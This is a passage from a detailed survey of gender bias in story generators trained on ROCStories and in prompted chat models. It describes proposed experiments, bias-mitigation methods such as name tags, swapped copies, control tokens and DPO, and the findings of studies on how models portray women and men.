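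### An experiment to separate the causes

The most informative test would reverse the skew in the corpus. A leftover preference from pretraining would push the generator towards male protagonists whatever the stories contained, while sharpening would exaggerate whichever gender was in the majority. Discarding about 45% of the male-led stories would leave a corpus in which 57.5% of the resolved protagonists were female. Researchers would also have to remove some first-person stories to keep their share the same, and train a comparison model on a sample of the same size with the original skew.

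The two explanations predict different results. In the original experiment, the odds of a male protagonist were 1.29 times as high in GPT-2's stories as in the human ones. The table shows what each cause would produce on its own in the reversed corpus, if pretraining multiplied the odds by the same factor there.

| Explanation | Male share after training on the original skew | Male share after training on the reversed skew |
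|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its data | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Pretraining pushes towards men | 63.5% | 49% |
| Training or decoding sharpens the majority | 63.5% | 36.5% |

A result between 36.5% and 49% could mean that both causes contribute. Differences between women's and men's names could also affect the result, since discarding stories changes how often male names occur but does not make them less varied.

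To separate the effect of decoding from that of training, researchers could generate stories from the same fine-tuned model with plain sampling, with a temperature of 0.7, with top-k sampling (k = 40), and with both. Because only the decoding would change, any difference beyond chance would come from it. With about 5,700 resolved stories per setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings would be about 0.9 points, small enough to detect a rise from 57.5% to 60.6%. Generating several stories per title would be better, because it would also show whether the gender skew for each title becomes stronger.

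If plain sampling still gave more than 57.5%, the excess would have to come from pretraining or fine-tuning. A copy of GPT-2 trained on ROCStories alone would show what happens without the web text. It would probably write worse stories, though, so a difference could reflect poorer learning as well as the missing pretraining. Saving the model at several points during fine-tuning would also help, because a preference left over from pretraining should fade as the model learns the corpus. A problem with rare patterns should be most visible in plots with few examples, such as women repairing cars.

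The researchers could then test for feedback by training new models on the generated stories, with and without the original corpus. Doing this once with plain sampling and once with the 2021 settings would show whether decoding alone can make the skew grow from one model to the next.

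## Ways to reduce gender bias in generated stories

Developers can try to reduce gender bias in generated stories by changing the training text, specifying which gender the generator should write about, adjusting its word choices, or editing the finished stories. Researchers have tried all four methods, and several have used ROCStories. But nobody appears to have trained a generator on the corpus with and without one of these methods and compared the gender bias in the resulting stories. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from dialogue, encyclopedia articles, film scripts and single sentences about jobs.

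Some remedies change how many protagonists are women, and others change how the stories portray women. Fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. For example, a generator could make women the protagonists of half its stories but still show only women cooking.

### Gendered name placeholders

Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, replaced the names in ROCStories with [MALE], [FEMALE] or, for names of unknown gender, [NEUTRAL], so "Tina cooked spaghetti" becomes "[FEMALE] cooked spaghetti". They did this because the corpus is small for training a generator, not to reduce bias. The corpus has few examples of any one name, and replacing names with tags gives the model thousands of examples of each tag.

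Replacing names with gender tags such as [MALE] leaves gender visible to the model and probably makes it easier to use. The model no longer has to learn that many separate names, such as Tina and Jennifer, share a gender, because everything the stories associate with women is linked to a single token. The tags also make characters of the same gender hard to tell apart, since Bill and Sam both become [MALE].

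As a side effect, a low temperature would no longer reduce a gender's share for having more names, which could reduce the skew. In the earlier invented example with 10 male and 20 female names, the male share at a temperature of 0.7 would be 60.6% instead of 67.5%. This effect matters less for the generator of Guan and colleagues, which continues a given first sentence, because that sentence usually introduces the protagonist.

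The generator is the small version of GPT-2, trained further in two stages. It was first trained on statements from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, rewritten as ordinary sentences. It was then fine-tuned on 88,344 ROCStories stories while also being trained to tell real stories from damaged ones, in which sentences had been shuffled, replaced or repeated. Human judges found its stories more logical than those of an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 in 51% of comparisons and less logical in 27.5%.

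The ATOMIC stage introduced a gender pattern that the original data did not have. To match the tags in the stories, Guan and colleagues changed every PersonX, the person who acts, to [MALE] and every PersonY to [FEMALE]. Applied to their own examples, the change gives:

| ATOMIC statement | Training text with tags |
|---|---|
| PersonX pays PersonY a compliment. PersonX wants to be nice. | [MALE] pays [FEMALE] a compliment. [MALE] wants to be nice. |
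| PersonX cooks spaghetti. PersonX wants to eat. | [MALE] cooks spaghetti. [MALE] wants to eat. |
| PersonX dates for years. PersonY will continue dating. | [MALE] dates for years. [FEMALE] will continue dating. |

The training set had 574,267 such ATOMIC examples, more than six for every story. In them a man acts, and a woman receives the action or reacts to it. This holds even for activities stereotypically associated with women, so the man cooks the spaghetti and would put on the make-up. Training on these examples could weaken the link between women and cooking but strengthen the link between men and taking action of any kind.

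Fine-tuning on the stories may have removed some of this pattern. Guan and colleagues also trained a version of the generator without the ATOMIC and ConceptNet stage, so a researcher could compare how often [FEMALE] is the subject of a sentence in each version's stories. They do not report this count. Randomly assigning [MALE] to PersonX in half of the statements and [FEMALE] in the other half would have avoided the problem with almost no extra work.

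In *MEGATRON-CNTRL*, Xu, Patwary and colleagues (2020) copied the name tags for a series of generators with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They took background knowledge only from ConceptNet, so their models did not learn from the altered ATOMIC sentences. In one of their sample stories, [FEMALE] gets a flat tyre on a road trip and calls roadside assistance. In a sample from Guan and colleagues, [MALE] breaks down in the snow and calls a tow truck. Two samples prove nothing about bias, but either team could have run thousands of matched comparisons like this one.

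### An audit of the tagged generator

Mehrabi and colleagues tested Guan and colleagues' story generator for bias. They wrote 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about XYZ", and filled them with the group words from their test of COMeT, including words for women and men. The generator produced 12,000 sentences from about 3,000 of these prompts. Automatic classifiers labelled each sentence for sentiment and for regard, the social esteem it expresses towards a group.

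Some religious groups received negative labels on up to 60% of their sentences, while others received almost none. Labels for the gender words also varied widely. The generator therefore treats groups differently, but the audit can't show whether the name tags contributed.

The team would have needed to train the same generator on stories with ordinary names to isolate the effect of the tags. Bias in the audited model could have come from any of four sources, namely GPT-2's web text, ConceptNet, ATOMIC and ROCStories. The prompts also contained group words such as "lawyer" instead of the tags. Sentiment scores do not measure who acts and who reacts, so a sentence in which a man rescues a grateful woman could score as positive for both.

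The labels are also only moderately reliable. On natural sentences from another collection, they matched human judgements 70.3% of the time for sentiment and 60.9% for regard.

### Neutral name placeholders

*Inferring the Reader* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the gendered tags with [Char_1], [Char_2] and [Char_3], partly to remove gender bias. Its system, CAST, fine-tunes GPT-2 on the tagged stories. CAST writes several candidates for each new sentence and uses a later version of COMeT to pick one that follows from the previous sentence. The user's chosen names replace the tags after the story is finished.

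If the tags hide gender completely, this method guarantees equal portrayal. Let s be a story with tags in place of names, and let g be the gender of the name that the user puts in afterwards. The program has already written s, so g cannot affect it:

P(s | g = female) = P(s | g = male) = P(s)

Tina and Tom would then be equally likely to cook, win a race or cry. The user would decide how many stories have female protagonists, and could choose half.

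The guarantee fails if the story contains other signs of gender, most obviously pronouns. Peng and colleagues describe replacing only names, but some output suggests that the tags also replaced many pronouns. One sample has "Finally Bob was back on Bob bike", where the second "Bob" seems to stand in for "his". Another has "Bob decided she would get married with Alice", so at least some pronouns survived. Words such as "wife", "mother" and "beard" can also reveal gender.

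It is also unclear how the team assigned the numbers. They replaced the "[MALE], [FEMALE], or [NEUTRAL]" tags already in the text with the three numbered ones. If [MALE] always became [Char_1], this only renamed the tags. If the numbers follow the order in which characters appear, the tags reveal much less about gender, although men may still appear first more often.

CAST could also affect agency, because the characters in its two-character stories take turns as the subject of a sentence. [Char_1] is the subject of sentences one, three and five, and [Char_2] is the subject of two and four. This is far more even than an ATOMIC statement whose actor is always male, as long as the user does not always enter the man's name first.

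Peng and colleagues did not measure gender bias, and their quality tests can't show how much the neutral tags harm the stories. Readers judged CAST's one-character stories more logical than those of the Guan and colleagues generator in 92% of comparisons and less logical in 4%, but the team had retrained the older generator with neutral tags too for this test. The clumsy "Bob bike" suggests that the tags make the writing somewhat less fluent.

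### Swapped copies of the stories

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the original text and adds a copy with the gendered words swapped. The usual method is a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". Suppose a simple program swaps the words in the paraphrased story about Tina, changing every "her" to "his":

> Tina cooked spaghetti for his girlfriend. It was hard work, and he felt proud of the result. She ate it all and told his how good it was. Then Tina took a bite and found it revolting. He was touched that she had lied to protect his feelings.

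The program reversed who cooks and who eats, but it left Tina's name unchanged because the list has no first names. It also wrote "told his" instead of "told him", because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". A program that identifies parts of speech can fix the pronoun, and a list of paired first names can supply a replacement for Tina. With the gendered tags, swapping [FEMALE] and [MALE] changes every name at once.

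A better program alone would not fix some of the problems with swapping gendered words. A story about a pregnancy becomes false when swapped, and paired words often differ in meaning. Srivastava and colleagues used a list of 124 words for each gender that pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". Dinan and colleagues point out that such lists are also incomplete. Theirs lacked "hag" and "wench", which are both common in their fantasy dialogues.

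The effect on the balance of protagonists is easy to calculate. If m is the male share of stories with a male or female protagonist, and the program adds swapped copies of a random fraction r of those stories, the new share is:

m′ = [m + r(1 − m)] / (1 + r)

Starting from the 57.5% in the test stories of Huang and colleagues, this gives:

| Stories with a swapped copy | Male share after augmentation |
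|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| 25% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 51.1% |
| All | 50% |

Adding gender-swapped copies of half of the stories removes two thirds of the skew. Copying all of them also equalises portrayal in the training text, because every plot with a woman also appears with a man. If the program swaps names one for one, neither gender is in the majority, so lowering the temperature should have little effect on the overall balance. Bias left over from pretraining could still make the model write about men more often.

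If the program copies only stories with a male or female protagonist, the share of gender-unresolved stories would also fall, from 25% of the corpus to about 14%. A generator trained on the result might write more stories with identifiable women and men, which would make it hard to compare with one trained on the original corpus. Duplicating the unresolved stories too would avoid this.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on DistilGPT2 in their privacy experiment. Swapped copies reduced gender bias after both ordinary and private training, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed about the same. In one pair of privately trained models, the gap in toxicity between male and female prompts was 0.098 without swapped copies and 0.065 with them.

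The team added gender-swapped copies of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text and measured how much extra bias private training caused. More copying was strongly associated with less extra bias in the balance of male and female words (correlation −0.97), but only weakly for sentiment (−0.28). Swapping may therefore correct the number of women in stories more reliably than the tone in which a generator writes about them.

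A language model can replace a word list for making the swaps. *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023) used both rules and GPT-3.5 to swap genders in fairy tales and the questions about them. Models that answered questions about the tales performed differently on the swapped versions, and training on both original and swapped text improved their performance. In a separate case study, a model prompted with swapped tales wrote stories that described characters' personalities more and their bodies less. This result is directly relevant to the appearance gap in ROCStories, but the case study changed the prompts, not the training data.

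### New text and control tokens

Dinan and colleagues paid people to write more balanced material for LIGHT, their collection of fantasy conversations, instead of swapping words automatically. Workers invented new characters and rewrote existing character descriptions for the opposite gender, turning a king into a queen and adjusting the details. The researchers asked for strong and diverse descriptions without stereotypes, and one of their examples was a woman who explores unknown lands.

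Even so, the workers created three times as many male characters as female ones. The team excluded the new male characters to restore the balance. If the makers of ROCStories commission more stories, asking workers for diversity will probably not be enough. They could tell each worker whether the protagonist should be a woman or a man, although this would not prevent a stereotyped plot.

Having people write new text is expensive, but it avoids the grammatical errors that come from swapping gendered words using a list. Dinan and colleagues added 2,629 character descriptions and 507 conversations, about 6% of the original dialogue. The new text alone reduced bias less than a combination of methods did.

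The team also tried control tokens, which are labels that control what kind of reply a model writes. Before training, a program sorts every reply by whether it contains female words, male words, both or neither, and adds the matching token to the input. The model learns to associate each token with that kind of reply, and a user can later choose the token.

A similar token for ROCStories could mark whether the protagonist is female, male or unresolved. The generator would then estimate P(story | title, token) instead of P(story | title). A developer could use the female and male tokens equally often to get roughly equal numbers of female and male protagonists, regardless of the split in the corpus. If the model sometimes ignored the token, the developer could detect this by counting the protagonists of each gender in the finished stories.

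This would not change how the stories portray women. Given the female token, the generator would imitate the corpus's stories about women, which emphasize appearance and family more. [FEMALE] already works like a control token when it appears in the first sentence of a story.

Dinan and colleagues' best model combined swapped copies, new text and control tokens. A classifier rated 10.37% of its replies offensive, compared with 14.25% for the ordinary model and 13.0% for the human replies. When the control token was set to produce no gendered words, human judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender and found the conversations just as engaging.

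The model did well in the automatic tests partly because, for each test reply, it received the token that matched the human answer, which indicated whether to use male or female words. A real user has no human answer to match and must decide what balance is right. The comparison with human judges avoids this problem because the token stayed the same throughout.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes unwanted examples before training. Mehrabi and colleagues used their sentiment and regard classifiers to remove ConceptNet statements that were positive or negative about a group. They then retrained the version of COMeT that learns from ConceptNet on the remaining neutral statements. Human raters judged 3,000 statements from the original and retrained models.

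| | Original COMeT | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Neutral, according to the sentiment classifier | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral, according to the regard classifier | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Quality, according to people | 55.8 | 49.9 |

With the filter, the share of statements that people rated neutral rose by 4.7 points, but quality fell by 5.9 points. By the automatic measures, the gain in neutrality was less than one point, which is small given the loss in quality. Mehrabi and colleagues did not apply the filter to the story generator they had audited.

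The same filter would work poorly on ROCStories. Stories need good and bad events, so removing everything with a positive or negative tone would leave few stories. The story about Tina's spaghetti also isn't hostile to women. A hostility classifier would keep every story in which a woman cooks for a man, even if no story had a man cooking for a woman.

Filtering by protagonist would be simpler. In the test stories of Huang and colleagues, removing 1,104 of the 4,231 stories with male protagonists would leave equal numbers with male and female protagonists. This is about 11% of all the stories, so the loss of training data would be modest. The filter would not change the differences in portrayal unless it also balanced topics such as cooking and sport. Balancing the data may also have little effect on a pretrained model. When Steed and colleagues balanced the online biographies used to fine-tune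 a pretrained classifier, the gender differences in its results stayed almost the same.

### Rewriting sentences to change agency

*POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) presents a program that edits finished sentences to give a character more or less agency. In one example, "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". The program relies on verb agency labels from the connotation frames research.

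The model was trained on 10,721 sentences from ROCStories, of which 3,834 had high agency, 4,151 neutral and 2,736 low. There were no pairs of sentences that differed only in agency, so the model learned by reconstructing sentences. A program hid the verbs that indicated the agency level and added a token for that level, and the model had to restore the original sentence. For example, given "Darla [hidden verb] a soft drink" and the token for low agency, it should produce "Darla wanted a soft drink".

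Filling in single verbs does not teach the model to reword a sentence. It therefore also trained on 45,000 pairs of paraphrases from film and television subtitles, with the agency verbs hidden in the input. The total loss adds the two tasks:

L = L(reconstruction) + L(paraphrase)

Each part of the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct words, so a lower loss means better predictions. To edit a new sentence, a user supplies the desired agency level instead of the original one.

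The program also boosts suitable verbs as it writes. Suppose l is the list of raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token. The boosted probabilities are:

P(next token) = softmax(l + β × A × w)

Here w selects the desired agency level, A records which tokens begin a verb of that level, and β sets the strength of the boost. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If A marks matches with a 1, setting β to 5, as the paper does, multiplies a matching verb's odds against an unmatched word by e⁵, or about 148. If a model gave "wanted" 95% and "ordered" 5%, a boost for high agency would change this to roughly 11% and 89%.

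In tests that required a change from high to low agency or the reverse, the program compared with two earlier systems as follows:

| System | Reached the target agency | Similarity of meaning (maximum 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *POWERTRANSFORMER* | 0.86 | 0.96 | 95.2 |
| BST, which translates a sentence into another language and back | 0.88 | 0.83 | 91.2 |
| PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal state | 0.13 | 0.95 | 106.1 |

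The figure of 0.86 overstates the program's success, because the same verb list is used to guide the program and to score its output. On the development set, boosting raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.89, partly by making the program more likely to use words that the scoring method counts.

Human ratings are a better test. Three judges compared each pair of edits, for 100 sentences in all. They preferred the program to all its rivals for reaching the target agency, and thought it preserved meaning better than BST, whose output they called gibberish 63% of the time. But they thought the program preserved meaning better without boosting, so stronger control meant losing some meaning.

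Some of the edits change the plot. Changing "Darla wanted a soft drink" to "Darla ordered a soft drink" is harmless in most stories, but changing "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class" would remove the reason for hiring a tutor in a story where Allie does so. The program edits each sentence alone, so it can't check whether the rest of the story still makes sense.

Its only trial on gender bias used 767 film scripts, in which 68% of the characters with an identified gender were men. The researchers rewrote the sentences about women to give them higher agency and left those about men unchanged. They then used a regression to measure how strongly agency was associated with male characters, with a positive number meaning that men had more agency.

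| | Original scripts | Rewritten scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High-agency verbs | 1.2 | −62.6 |
| Low-agency verbs | −0.3 | 8.7 |

The paper presents this as a successful reduction of bias, but the program overcorrected. Men had somewhat more agency in the original scripts, whereas women had so much more in the rewritten ones that agency alone may almost have revealed a character's gender. It would be more sensible to rewrite only some of the sentences and stop when the gap reaches zero. Women would still be only 32% of the characters, since rewriting verbs doesn't add characters.

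Nobody appears to have used the program to rewrite ROCStories before training, or to edit the output of a generator trained on it.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Developers of chat models often train them on people's preferences between two answers. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this without a separate model to score the answers. If a is the preferred text and b the rejected one, its loss is:

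L = −log σ(β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a text, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives to the same text, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities.

The loss depends only on how the preferred text's probability changes relative to the rejected text's. Suppose both texts start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred text to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred text.

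This may explain a striking failure in a comparison by Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*. The task was to complete a sentence about a person in one of 20 occupations, such as "The nurse was". Each sentence had to include a word for agency, such as "confident", and a word for concern for others, such as "caring". Mahesh tested several methods, including these:

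| Method | Sentences with both kinds of word | Different word pairs (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 750 good examples | 99.87% | 100 |
| DPO on 750 pairs of good and bad examples | about 4.5% | 24 |
| Decoding that forces both kinds of word | 100% | 13 |

After DPO, about 66% of the sentences contained neither kind of word. The model had apparently learned to avoid the bad examples without learning to write the good ones. Forced decoding always met the requirement, but it repeated phrases such as "confident and caring" for one occupation after another.

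Mahesh's experiment is too narrow to support the conclusion that preference training can't teach a model to combine two requirements. Fine-tuning used four times the learning rate of DPO, and its examples came from 18 templates filled with the same 20 words that the test counted. The fine-tuned model's score of 99.87% shows that it learned those templates very well. The experiment also did not compare sentences about women with sentences about men, so it measured balanced wording rather than gender bias itself.

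*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO to train a model to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning. A person edits the preferred version, and a model generates the rejected one. This method suits openly biased sentences, which an editor can recognise one at a time.

The bias in ROCStories is harder to correct with rewards, because an editor has no reason to reject any single story such as Tina's. A reward for single stories would have to penalise every story in which a woman cooks, which would replace one distortion with another. Scoring a batch of stories together could work better. The reward might fall as the male share of main characters in 100 stories moved away from 50%, with similar terms for cooking, sport or risk. Chance alone would move that share by about five points, so training would need many batches.

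No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried preference or reward training against gender bias in a generator trained on ROCStories.

### Instructions to chat models

Users can also ask a chat model directly for balanced stories, without training it further. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tested a more elaborate version of this called BAME. They asked three chat models for 24 short stories about people in an occupation and counted the characters by gender and ethnicity. They then told each model the counts, asked it to explain them, and included the explanation in a new request for balanced stories.

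Across 25 occupations and 5,400 stories, representation improved by 2% to 20%. The explanations may not account for all of this improvement, because the final request also specified balanced genders within each ethnicity, whereas the simpler comparison request specified only balanced genders and ethnicities overall. A fair test would use requests that differ only in the explanation.

Asking for 24 stories at once also makes gender balance easier to achieve, because each new character can depend on the earlier ones. The GPT-2 generator of Huang and colleagues writes each story without access to the others. With a generator like this, the developer has to set the balance, for example with control tokens.

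Instructions seem to work better for some biases than for others. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested two methods on models that can process images as well as text. One put fairness instructions in the prompt, and the other had the model criticise and revise its own story. Both reduced bias in characters' profiles and in how the models framed the story. They were less effective against bias in emotional expression and in agency, which includes how often each character is the grammatical subject. A rewriting program that targets verbs might therefore still be useful after a model has followed instructions about who should be in the story.

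### Tests on ROCStories generators

The methods differ in how closely researchers have connected them to the corpus:

| Method | Use with ROCStories | Closest test of gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered name tags | Generators by Guan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues | Audit by Mehrabi and colleagues, with no untagged version |
| Neutral name tags | Generator by Peng and colleagues | None found |
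| Swapped copies | None found | Dialogue and encyclopedia text |
| New text and control tokens | None found | Dialogue |
| Filtering | None found | COMeT's statements about social groups |
| Rewriting | Single sentences in *POWERTRANSFORMER* | Film scripts |
| DPO | None found | Single sentences |
| Instructions | None found | Stories by chat models |

Gender-swapped copies of the stories are the most promising remedy to test first. They can balance the number of male and female protagonists and the plots they appear in, they require no new writing, and they had little effect on how well DistilGPT2 predicted text. Four versions of the same GPT-2 would be enough for a useful experiment, trained on the original stories, stories with gendered tags, stories with neutral tags, and stories with swapped copies added. All four should generate stories for the same titles with the same decoding settings.

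Huang and colleagues' method would need a small change to handle the neutral tags, because it would count a story about [Char_1] with no *he* or *she* as unresolved. Researchers would first have to insert names and matching pronouns. People should also compare the stories for quality, since a model could remove all bias by writing only bland stories.

Such an experiment would show how to repair a kind of generator that other models now far outperform. In *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), people rated ROCStories continuations from 1 to 5. Stories from Guan and colleagues' generator scored 3.00 for logic and 2.62 for interest. GPT-3, given only three example stories and no fine-tuning, scored 4.37 and 3.57, close to the human writers' 4.48 and 3.77. A developer who wants good short stories today would probably start with a prompted model, where changes to the ROCStories training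 text would have little or no effect.

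## Gender in stories written by prompted chat models

Language models that nobody fine-tuned on ROCStories also portray women and men differently, so the corpus can't be the only source of that pattern. How often women appear is less consistent. The same chat model can write mostly about women, mostly about men or almost never about female characters, depending on what a user asks for. (A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests.)

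Frequency and portrayal need separate measures. Frequency is how many of the characters are female, and portrayal is what the stories suggest about them.

### GPT-3 and the opening sentences of novels

Lucy and Bamman tested GPT-3 in 2021, a few months before Huang and colleagues published their ROCStories experiment. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and was not yet a chat model. Lucy and Bamman took 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary books, chose ten sentences about each, and had GPT-3 continue every sentence five times. They compared these continuations with the passages that followed the same sentences in the books.

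GPT-3's stories had more masculine characters than feminine ones, and so did the books. To study portrayal, Lucy and Bamman used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. For each topic t, they calculated the difference between its average share of stories with feminine (F) and masculine (M) main characters:

ΔT(t) = P(t | F) − P(t | M)

The family topic's share was 1.4 percentage points higher in stories about feminine characters, and the politics topic's share was 0.8 points lower.

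The opening sentences accounted for some of these differences. GPT-3 sometimes made the same character "he" in one continuation and "she" in another, which allowed Lucy and Bamman to pair stories that began identically. In these pairs, the difference for family halved to 0.7 points. The difference for appearance hardly changed, from 0.7 to 0.6, so GPT-3 linked women with appearance even when the prompt did not.

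Even when the prompt gave a female character a powerful verb, she scored lower on power in the rest of the story, on average, than male characters did across all prompts.

### How often women appear

Newer models often write about women when a request names an occupation. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten chat models for the opening of a story about a person in one of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 openings per occupation, each in a new conversation. A program assigned gender from the character's name and was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked.

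Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in five. The median male share across the listed occupations is 47.3% in the US workforce but was below 20% in every model's stories.

The models nevertheless kept a stereotyped order of occupations. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with people's ratings of how male each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

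τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of occupations that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.46 and 0.74, so the rankings agreed on 73% to 87% of pairs. Every model matched the ratings better than it matched the actual workforce, though for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.03.

Women can become more common in every occupation without changing how the occupations rank by their share of women. In an invented example, women are 90% of nurses, 40% of lawyers and 5% of carpenters. Multiplying the odds of a female character by six raises these shares to 98%, 80% and 24%. Most lawyers are now women, but carpenters are still the most likely to be men.

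Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and 82% of its protagonists were male. Huang and colleagues found 63.5% after fine-tuning GPT-2 on ROCStories, so the corpus may have reduced a male bias already present in the model. But they used a smaller version of GPT-2 and prompted it with story titles rather than occupations.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training on example answers and people's preferences caused the shift towards women. Comparing GPT-2 XL with newer models can't establish this, because they also differ in size and pretraining text. The rise in women's share after OLMo's instruction tuning is better evidence.

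Requests that do not mention a job can give the opposite result. For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025), five models wrote 148,082 simple stories for children. Some prompts asked only for a story, while others added traits that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of women or men, such as empathy or assertiveness. The researchers counted gendered words and subtracted the female share from the male share:

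Gap = C(male) − C(female)

Without added traits, the gap was between 0.39 and 0.47 for four of the models, so about 69% to 73% of their gendered words were male. The exception was the smallest model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for which 47% were male. It also received the lowest ratings for story quality.

Adding one stereotypically female trait reduced the male share of gendered words in GPT-4o's stories from about 72% to 61%, and adding a stereotypically male one raised it to 76%. Because the method counts words rather than protagonists, a story about a girl with a talkative father and two brothers could count as mostly male.

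In the Reddit experiment by Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, GPT-3.5 also wrote male protagonists more often than female ones when it answered first- or second-person prompts with third-person stories.

Female characters were rarest in stories about animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models an unfinished story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The models continued it with at most three sentences, and a program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the 23,800 stories and feminine in 2.2%. The other 57.2% used "it", another neutral pronoun, or no pronoun.

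The models varied widely. OLMo 3 left the animal without a gender in 85.3% of its stories, while GPT-5.1 made it masculine in 65.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest share of feminine animals, at 3.8%. Changing the temperature made little difference, so decoding settings probably do not explain the result.

GPT-4o took part in three of these experiments, and its results show how much depends on the request and the measure:

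| Request | Basis for gender | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a story about someone in a named occupation | Character's name | More than 80% women in the median occupation |
| Simple story for a child | All gendered words | About 72% male |
| Continuation of a story about an animal | Animal's pronouns | 40.2% masculine, 2.8% feminine, 57.0% neither |

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have tried to correct bias in stories about occupations, which researchers often test, but not in stories about animals. This explanation is consistent with the table, but the experiments do not test it.

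### How the stories portray women and men

Models that write about women more often than men still describe the two differently. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked three models for short character profiles and biographies of people in 63 occupations. When the prompt did not specify a gender, women appeared more often than men on average. The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender.

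They compared these words with the distinctive words in texts whose prompts specified a woman or a man. The two sets of words were more similar on average for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5. Even when the prompt did not ask for a woman, GPT-4o-mini therefore described women more as it did when asked for one. The texts were profiles and biographies rather than stories, but the result shows that how often women appear and how they are portrayed can change separately.

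Models also write different bedtime stories for daughters and sons. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only whether the child was a daughter or a son. They repeated each request five times for 35 countries of family origin and 12 storytellers, such as a mother or an uncle. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they had 62,873 stories.

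The researchers counted words from existing lists for agency, communion (warmth and connection with others) and other qualities. If ρ is the number of such words per 1,000 tokens, the basic comparison is

G = log(ρ for sons / ρ for daughters)

and the percentage change is 100 × (e^G − 1). For agency, G was 0.082 after adjustment for the model, country and storyteller, which gives 8.5%. The main results were:

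| Type of word | Per 1,000 tokens, daughters | Per 1,000 tokens, sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

These differences are far too small for a parent to notice in any one story. In a 150-token story, a son would hear about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than a daughter. But the overall direction was the same for every storyteller and country, so a child who hears hundreds of such stories would encounter a consistent difference.

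It is doubtful that readers would notice more agency. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their ratings agreed well with each other. These ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the word counts for communion, but only 0.25 for agency, which was not clearly different from zero. The 8.5% difference is therefore one of vocabulary, and may not mean that characters in the stories for sons achieve more.

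The study also varied the listener's gender, not the protagonist's, and counted words about every character. Stories for sons may simply have more boys in them. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing bedtime stories about girls with those about boys, and reported a marked difference in attributes related to appearance.

For a comparison with human writers, the best evidence is the Reddit experiment. Besides the gaps in appearance and intellect, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz measured four other qualities. The table gives the average for female protagonists minus the average for male ones, in standard deviations:

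| Quality | Human writers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (pleasantness) | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Arousal (excitement) | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance (being in control) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The gap in power between women and men was about twice as wide in GPT-3.5's stories as in the human-written stories from Reddit. Yet GPT-3.5 gave both women and men more power on average than the human writers did. Its women averaged 0.24 on power, above the human writers' men at −0.38.

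The team standardised the human and GPT-3.5 scores together, so the wider gap is not a result of separate scales.

### What this means for ROCStories

These studies can't show how much ROCStories contributed to the stereotypes in GPT-2's stories, because pretraining text could teach a model the same associations.

They also cannot show whether a chat model amplifies a skew, because most developers do not publish the training data, and human stories written from the same prompts, such as the Reddit stories, are no substitute for it. Muthukumarana and colleagues had no human stories for comparison and do not claim amplification.

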